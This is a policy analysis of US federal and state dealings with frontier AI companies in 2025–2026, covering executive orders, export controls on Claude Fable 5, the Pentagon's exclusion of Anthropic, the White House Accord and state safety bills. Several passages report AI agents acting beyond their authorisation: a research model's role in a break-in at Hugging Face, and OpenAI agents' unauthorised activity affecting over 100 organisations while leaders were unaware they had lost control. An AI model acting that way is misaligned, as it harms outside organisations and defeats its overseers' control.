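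Anthropic's arrangement has a different weakness, a conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR doesn't have that conflict, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that its team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice.

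### Is the companies' own restraint enough?

Jensen Huang thinks AI companies already have enough reason to be careful. At an event in September, he called safety "job one" and an engineering problem, Zee News reports. He said a company that lacks confidence in a product should take its time and not release it. He also said the market rewards products people can trust, so "We don't need any new laws." Mark Zuckerberg says users will avoid agents that ignore their instructions, and companies face significant liability if their models cause harm. He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to wait.

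GPT-6.1 Astra fits this argument well because its faults would have annoyed paying customers, but the Hugging Face break-in does not fit it. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI had no launch to delay and no customers to lose. Much of the damage also fell on another company. Huang also says that a company should pause if it feels that things are out of control, but in early July OpenAI's leaders did not know that they had lost control.

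Liability could cover harm to outsiders, but only after it has happened. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution takes the opposite view from Huang and wants to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, makes a similar case when interviewed in Vellante's *The AI control gap* (2026). He says governments require banks to hold enough funds and power plants to have safety procedures, rather than waiting for a nuclear meltdown and letting the victims sue. Vellante adds that the White House Accord created no public authority that could demand access or punish a company for breaking its commitments.

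One reply is that a regulator would face the same technical problem as the companies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers do not know how to evaluate even the simplest systems effectively. A law that required a passing score could therefore make people wrongly confident that a model is safe. But even without a perfect test, a regulator could require companies to report incidents promptly or to pause after a serious alert. Weak tests also undermine Huang's position, because he relies on companies to know when their confidence is justified.

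Altman and Vice President JD Vance both reject competition as an excuse. Vance's advice to executives who fear what they are making was "if you are building Frankenstein, stop." Altman criticised companies that will act responsibly only if others do, and said there should be "no qualifier". He named no company, but Anthropic's February rewrite contains such a qualifier, and OpenAI's 2025 framework had one too, in its clause on competitors' practices.

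The pauses only partly support Huang, because most of what is known about company decisions comes from the companies, which have reason to publicise their caution. If safety staff objected to ten launches in a year and managers delayed two, the public would probably hear about the two delays, while the other eight objections would stay in internal messages unless something went wrong. Serious incidents can also stay hidden. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, after a review it had been carrying out since the Hugging Face incident.

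## How presidents and federal agencies dealt with AI companies

None of those releases needed a federal agency's approval, because Congress has never given an agency the authority to require it. Officials who wanted to influence a frontier model had to use powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as keeping sensitive technology out of hostile countries.

| Power | What officials can do with it | Main use on AI developers |
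|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Stop buying a company's products, and make contractors stop using them in federal work | The Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026 |
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners can get a technology | The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| Emergency powers | Demand information from industry, put government orders first, block dealings with foreigners | President Biden required safety test results in 2023 |
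| Consumer protection | Demand documents, and sue over deceptive claims or unfair practices | The FTC opened an industry-wide inquiry in 2026 |
| Testing agreements | Examine a model that the company hands over | The Commerce Department's testing centre examines new models |

The emergency powers come mainly from two laws. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president require companies to fill government orders before other customers' orders, and collect information about industries that matter to national defence. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Congress didn't write either law with AI model releases in mind, and a president who used one to halt an American company's training run would probably be sued.

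Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* That ended the requirement, since an executive order lasts only as long as the sitting president wants it to, but the testing centre Biden's officials had set up survived.

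### From ninety days to thirty

Trump's officials began drafting an order on frontier models in 2026, partly because Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding software flaws. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before release. The National Security Agency, which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, would test the models in secret, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. A former official told CyberScoop that agencies had previously needed "a lot of hand holding" from the companies but now felt ready to run the tests themselves.

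The industry helped shape the draft order but disagreed about it. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted its 90-day period cut to 14 days. Some of the events that followed are better established than others.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
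| Week of 18 May | Three White House officials brief David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, who says he can live with the draft but wants a shorter window | Unnamed sources |
| Night of 20 May | Sacks starts to object | Unnamed sources |
| Morning of 21 May | Sacks calls Trump without warning White House staff | An unnamed senior official, quoted by Politico |
| Before the ceremony on 21 May | Musk and Zuckerberg also contact Trump | Three unnamed people, cited by The Washington Post; Musk and Meta deny it |
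| 21 May | Trump calls off the signing, with some executives already on their way to Washington | Trump's public remarks |
| 2 June | Trump signs an order with a window of up to 30 days | The published text |

Musk wrote on X that the report was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said that Zuckerberg had also talked to Trump only afterwards. If both accounts of the timing are true, neither conversation can have caused the cancellation. White House call records could show when the conversations took place.

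The case for Sacks's influence is stronger. Mint, summarising the Post, reports that he argued companies would feel compelled to seek clearance regardless of the order's wording, that reviews could delay even minor updates, and that a later administration could turn the system into a weapon. Officials replied that minor updates were exempt and that Trump's order would not bind future presidents anyway. They also argued that China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure if nobody reviewed the models first. Sacks thought long reviews would help China more, by slowing American companies.

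Trump told reporters that he "didn't like" the draft and thought it could be "a blocker". This matches what Sacks reportedly told him that morning. But Trump had long called AI regulation a threat to American leadership, so he may have needed little persuading. He also may not have paid close attention to the text until the day he was due to sign it.

The signed order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, works as follows.

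1. The NSA and other agencies build a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can repair their systems early.

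Thirty days is therefore a maximum, and the period ends when the model is released to trusted partners. Several news reports wrongly said it ends at the public release. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. No agency can block a release under the order, and section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. The cancelled draft had the same disclaimer.

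Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found two notable differences: the signed order shortens the window and requires the drafters of the testing system to consult the commerce secretary as well.

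Whoever changed Trump's mind got a 12-day delay and a shorter review window. The draft set the window at 90 days, the companies wanted 14, and the signed order set it at 30, which is a good result for the companies unless officials had started high in order to bargain. However, Sacks's main objection, that a voluntary review could become mandatory, applies equally to 30 days and 90. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats the signing as a fundamental shift away from the administration's hands-off approach. The popular account, in which a few billionaires killed the order, omits that most of it became policy less than two weeks later.

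### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, Anthropic received a directive signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected companies. Under the directive, any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, would need an export licence to use either model, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis cited in News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

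American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export. Anthropic said the directive was so broad that it effectively had to disable the models, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that it did so late that evening. The Commerce Department caused the suspension, which applied to all users because Anthropic had difficulty separating foreign users from American ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

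The government was worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, it said that the flaws people had found this way were "relatively simple" and that other models could find them too. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would halt practically all new releases. If other public models could find the same flaws, taking Fable 5 offline prevented little harm. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic also said the government had given it no detailed written support for its position.

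Anthropic sent officials to Washington. In late June the Commerce Department let some companies and government bodies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July. Mythos 5 went back only to vetted American organisations, but Anthropic had never planned to release it widely.

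The directive did not violate the June order. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already have by law. In practice, though, the arrangement differed little from a licensing system. Lutnick announced that his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The same day, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, thanked companies for cooperating with the order on access to models and on testing their safeguards.

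After Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days, developers had a good reason to volunteer. Sacks had predicted this kind of pressure, though he expected the worst of it from a future administration. The episode also shows how much the choice of official matters, since the department that gained a consulting role in the June order already had a far stronger power.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

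The government's other big confrontation with Anthropic began over a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put a model on classified networks. The Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and in September 2025 it demanded to use Claude for "all lawful uses". By Anthropic's account, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises from a court filing, the company then dropped every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and to power lethal autonomous weapons.

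The Pentagon refused those terms. On 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Trump ordered all agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their military work.

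Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how the courts reached opposite results on similar facts.

| | Federal court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
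| Broadest form of misconduct | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | 27 August: set the designation aside | 25 September: upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes, and it violated the First Amendment | No, it resulted from the contract dispute |

The appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, regardless of the company's motives. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. She thought the word covered only deceptive or subversive acts, since it follows "sabotage" in the statute. She warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that openly enforced a restriction officials disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

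The majority's reading matters more for AI safety than the contract did, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If the ruling stands, a defence secretary could treat any of those refusals as a supply chain risk, but would still have to show that excluding the product was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough.

The courts also disagreed about motive. Judge Rita Lin in California found that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The appeals court noted that the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic for years while the company publicly advocated limits on AI. Both findings fit a dispute that started over contract terms and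 became personal.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

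The Pentagon wanted Claude without Anthropic's limits. Anthropic refused to remove them, so it lost the contract and the Pentagon ended up without Claude. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's November share sale, and the appeals court noted that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Anthropic's limits apply only to Claude, so if another developer sells the Pentagon a model for all lawful uses, those limits will have had little effect on how the military uses AI.

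### A testing centre with $10 million

The Commerce Department's testing centre, the civilian agency with the most relevant expertise, had a minor part in the government's dealings with AI companies. The centre, recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The Associated Press reported on the centre's condition in November, in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that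 companies don't always want weak regulators, although a centre that can't block a release would place little burden on OpenAI.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention. No altered report has come to light, but outsiders could not detect one while the centre publishes nothing.

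The June order also imposed secrecy. It put the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter and classified the test of their hacking skills. There are good reasons to keep such a test from hackers, but the secrecy also prevents voters and legislators from knowing whether a model passed or whether anyone acted on the result.

### The Accord, clause by clause

The administration considered handing some of this work to the industry. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who saw a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation covering the developers of the most advanced models, but the draft stalled. The White House Accord of 29 September instead calls for each company to supervise itself and for the companies to set standards in meetings with one another.

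Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord with Trump, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The table paraphrases the accord's text from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

| Clause | What each company promises | What the clause leaves open |
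|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not hack into systems | Which results should stop a release |
| Internal team | To empower staff to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Whether those staff can overrule managers |
| Outside assessment | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Who chooses the auditor, how it tests, and what it may publish |
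| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | How soon, and what happens if they are not |
| Shared standards | To meet the other companies regularly and agree on best practices | Any deadline |
| Future law | Nothing now, though it "may make sense to codify these steps" later | When, and with what penalties |

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord sets up neither a common auditor nor a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) stresses that it is voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

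The promises would change some companies more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees and had pledged to bring in outside evaluators. Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind had little or no board oversight of risk in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded. If those three create independent committees that receive auditors' reports, the Accord will have had a visible effect, although Zuckerberg and Musk would still have enough votes to replace their companies' directors.

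The FTC could give companies more reason to keep their promises. It can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it might have a case against one that advertised its compliance with the Accord while ignoring it, though nobody has tested this argument on AI safety commitments. The morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson disclosed the commission's industry-wide inquiry into AI harms. An inquiry lets the FTC demand internal documents, a power the Accord doesn't give any official. But it doesn't let the FTC order a pause, and a lawsuit over deception would normally come after the harm.

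Startup founders and investors in San Francisco were delighted with the administration's approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, but the new term did not change any company's duties.

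### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton previously headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The other leaders are Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor was formerly a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture capital firms, as Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* points out.

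The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

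By early November, the White House said that Trump had formally established the force. He has also commissioned a separate report on AI's risks from his council of science and technology advisers. Sacks, who reportedly stopped the May order, now serves on that council and will help advise the president on whether AI needs more oversight.

The force reports to Trump and Wiles. Ferguson's role on it may conflict with the investigation he leads into companies whose success the force exists to promote. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge presents model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes consumer protection, privacy and civil rights aside. Clayton has mostly emphasised competition, telling The Wall Street Journal that "The risk of not being first is high."

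The task force may have been created partly because Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after the resignation, but Amodei's essay and OpenAI's disclosures about its agents came out in the same weeks, so the order of events isn't enough to separate their effects.

### When officials got their way

| Case | What officials wanted | What the companies wanted | Result |
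|---|---|---|---|
| May–June order | Up to 90 days' access to new models | OpenAI broadly agreed; others wanted 14 days | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees |
| Fable 5 | No foreign access without a licence | Anthropic wanted to keep the model available | Offline for 19 days, then restored |
| Pentagon contract | Claude for all lawful uses | Anthropic wanted two limits | The Pentagon lost Claude; Anthropic lost the contract |
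| Accord | Self-policing without a slowdown | Amodei, Altman and Musk wanted a slower pace; Huang and Zuckerberg saw no need | Voluntary controls, with nothing on pace |

Officials had the most power when they could act on a single company without its consent. Without needing Congress, Lutnick got Fable 5 taken down with only a letter, and Hegseth could exclude Claude before any judge had reviewed his reasons. Both were dealing with Anthropic, however, which was already on bad terms with the administration. It is unclear whether Lutnick would have done the same to a company whose leader was closer to Trump.

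Even so, Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's terms, because it could manage without the contract. It had much less choice about Fable 5, since ignoring an export control can be a crime.

Opponents of oversight were most successful in May, when the measure covered the whole industry and needed only one person's signature. Officials and OpenAI's lobbyist were on one side, and some companies and a former official who invests in technology were on the other, so the dispute was not really between government and business. OpenAI's support did not save the 90-day window.

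In September, executives disagreed about slowing down and the Accord avoided the subject, which suggests that their opposing influences cancelled out. But Trump had threatened to prosecute companies that slowed down together, so he might have refused even a unanimous request. In that case, the executives' disagreement made no difference, and the president got the policy he preferred.

Letters, orders and court rulings document Lutnick's directive and Hegseth's designation, but Sacks's call, the request for 14 days and the testing centre's new reporting line are known mainly from anonymous sources, some of whom had reason to shape the story. For instance, White House staff who had spent weeks on the May draft might have preferred blaming a last-minute phone call to admitting that the president had never liked it. Because officials' use of formal powers leaves a clearer record than executives'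 private conversations, it is easy to underestimate the influence of those conversations and impossible to say by how much.

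## How AI safety bills changed between draft and law

Influence on a bill is easier to trace than influence through phone calls, because legislatures publish each version of a bill and companies often publish letters about what they want changed. Anyone can compare these documents to see whose wishes the final text matches. California and New York have produced the longest such records on frontier models.

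### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a California state senator who later ran for Congress, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that March. Before training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a developer had to determine whether it could rule out "hazardous capabilities", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties. If it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to be able to shut the model down, and it could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained.

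The table compares that draft with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed in August. The last column covers SB 53, which became law a year later, and is based on the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' summary, *SB 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
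| Activities banned if the risk is unreasonable | Training and release | Release | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Not required | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| New regulator | Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board inside an existing agency | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent |
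| Maximum fine | 10% of development costs, then 30% | 10% of computing costs, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 got weaker in most respects as it moved through the legislature, but legislators also added the yearly outside audit.

Wiener made the largest cuts to SB 1047 on 15 August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them with reasons. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division because stakeholders worried about bureaucracy, and removed the perjury penalty. He replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", the usual standard in accident law. Fines would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had reason to present the cuts as harmless clarifications. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill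 but made it more likely to pass the Assembly.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Amodei described the amended bill as "halfway" between the original and the version the company had suggested (Anthropic, 2024). The passed text supports that description.

| What Anthropic wanted | What the legislature passed |
|---|---|
| A regulator with less power to prescribe methods | No Frontier Model Division, but an existing agency could issue binding rules for auditors |
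| Little enforcement before harm occurs | Fines only after harm or an imminent threat, though the attorney general could seek a court order earlier |
| No duty on cloud providers to check their customers | Duty kept |
| More time to report incidents | Still 72 hours |
| Narrower whistleblower protections | Mostly kept, with lighter duties for contractors |

The August amendments are good evidence that Anthropic had some influence over the text, because they met the central requests among the specific ones it had made beforehand. Others had asked for changes too. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) credits amendments, including those intended to help open-source developers, to "Anthropic and others". Brookings says Anthropic was responsible for the limit on lawsuits before harm occurs, and treats that limit as a major loss of protection.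 But Brookings overstates the limit, since the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene early, which was one of Anthropic's remaining complaints.

Amodei concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, and Google and Meta raised concerns with Wiener, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained even after the August amendments.

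Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also said rules should depend on how people use a system and on evidence about its risks.

Governor Newsom's objection to size limits in SB 1047 doesn't explain much, because exactly a year after vetoing it he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its fuller duties for companies with high revenue. His demand for evidence better explains what changed between the two bills. The third paragraph of his veto message may also help explain the changes. It noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which could reflect worry about losing investment or just politeness to an important industry.

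### The experts' report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In June 2025 they recommended a "trust but verify" policy, under which companies would disclose how they manage risks and report serious incidents, and the law would protect employees who raise concerns. They did not endorse any bill.

The order of events suggests that their report influenced SB 53. The Senate had passed Wiener's new bill 37–0 on 28 May, and the Assembly later added the duties to publish safety frameworks, issue a report on each new model and disclose incidents. The final law was still much weaker than SB 1047. The law firm Steptoe stresses that it lacks the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals.

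The Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, sent legislators a long comparison of the bill's clauses with the experts' recommendations. This was politically sensible because Newsom had commissioned the experts' report and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed it. The experts' influence is also hard to separate from Newsom's, since he had set up the group and Wiener knew from experience that Newsom could stop the bill.

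Legislators changed the bill again late in the process. The Secure AI Project's letter describes a version in which the attorney general received incident reports and could update the definition of a large developer. In the final bill, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the state's technology department can only recommend changes to that definition.

Eight business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 53. Its supporters included AI safety organisations, labour unions and the University of California. No frontier developer appears on either side of the official list of 9 September 2025, although Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill. Official lists are therefore an incomplete record of what companies wanted. A company that dislikes a bill can also let its trade association object instead of opposing it under its own name.

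SB 53 is a weaker deterrent to catastrophe than SB 1047 would have been, because its fines are much smaller. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation under SB 1047, but can be fined at most $1 million under SB 53. However, SB 1047's large fines would have applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 is easier to use against dishonesty because it lets the state fine a large developer for making a false statement or breaking its own safety framework, even if nobody has been hurt.

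Supporters of SB 53 argued that it required little compared with what companies already did voluntarily. The law makes companies' safety promises enforceable but lets each company decide what to promise. A developer that drops a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, only has to follow its current framework.

### What New York's governor changed

In New York, the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who has since run for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it through a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill changing it. The promise isn't legally binding, but according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, legislators have never broken one.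 Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul had a strong bargaining position. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a reported threat to veto the bill or replace all of it with the text of California's SB 53. Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom had called that law a blueprint for other states.

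SB 53's terms are public, so they can stand in for Hochul's opening offer. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the legislature's version. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the resulting law, as does the law firm Fisher Phillips.

| | Legislature, June 2025 | Hochul's opening offer, based on SB 53 | Final text |
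|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above a computing threshold | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plans | Adopt a protocol before release, give it to the authorities and review it yearly | Publish a safety framework | Publish a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
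| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| New oversight office | No | No | Yes |

Hochul got nearly everything she wanted on penalties. The two sides began $29 million apart on repeat violations, and the final figure was $2 million from her offer. The legislators kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained an oversight office that California doesn't have. But a company can take time to determine that an incident has occurred, and Berman and Oberfield (2025) point out in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that it can also qualify its report by explaining what other parties controlled. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls the rules watered down but credits legislators with winning back measures that go beyond California's.

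Hochul signed the original New York bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments cut the maximum fines for developers to a tenth of those in the original bill. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul clearly influenced the text, which moved towards her proposal after she threatened a veto. It is much harder to tell who influenced her. AI companies could have persuaded her to lower the fines. She may also have wanted developers to face similar rules in New York and California, a benefit that Morrison Foerster mentions. And Trump had ordered federal action against state AI laws a week before she signed, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Copying California would have offered limited protection, though, because his order threatened California too.

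### Audits return

Illinois brought back mandatory independent audits of frontier developers in 2026 with SB 315. The idea spread to Congress, where a bipartisan draft in June proposed audits every six months. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that auditing had support from both large developers and safety advocates (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

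Even when companies support audits, the questions of who should choose the auditors and what power they should have remain open. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic praised outside audits as a flexible form of regulation but worried that SB 1047 would let a state agency write binding rules for them. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, address these questions. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditor misconduct.

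SB 813 is closely related to the system proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which works as follows.

1. The government licenses private organisations to set safety standards.
2. A developer may choose to have one of them certify it.
3. A certified developer gets protection from some lawsuits over how customers misuse its models.
4. The government can withdraw the licence of an organisation that does its job badly.

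Supporters hope private organisations could hire experts and update their standards faster than a state agency. The main objection is that developers would choose who judges them. A certifier that lost clients by being strict would have a reason to relax its standards, much as credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Having many private regulators, as *Both eyes open* proposed, would not solve this, because a company that wanted an easy certificate would need to find only one lenient regulator.

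The legal protection is also controversial. Lawsuits give companies a reason to prevent harms that standards don't anticipate, and a certificate would weaken that reason. Evaluators still disagree about how to test models, so nobody knows how well a certificate would predict safety. But a developer has little reason to volunteer for inspection if it gets nothing in return. SB 1047 avoided this trade by requiring audits.

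### Washington's attempts to override the states

Most large technology companies would prefer a single federal law to fifty state ones. Policy analysts said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that these companies have increasingly lobbied Congress for a law that displaces state rules. Congress has so far refused to pass one.

| Date | Proposal or action | Effect on state laws | Result |
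|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | A ten-year freeze on AI rules | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Attempt to add preemption to the yearly defence bill | Displacement of state AI rules | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Federal lawsuits, and loss of some broadband money | No court ruling that state AI laws are preempted |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Asked Congress for a single, light national standard | No statute |
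| 4 June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's draft | A three-year freeze on rules about how companies build models | Split into separate bills |
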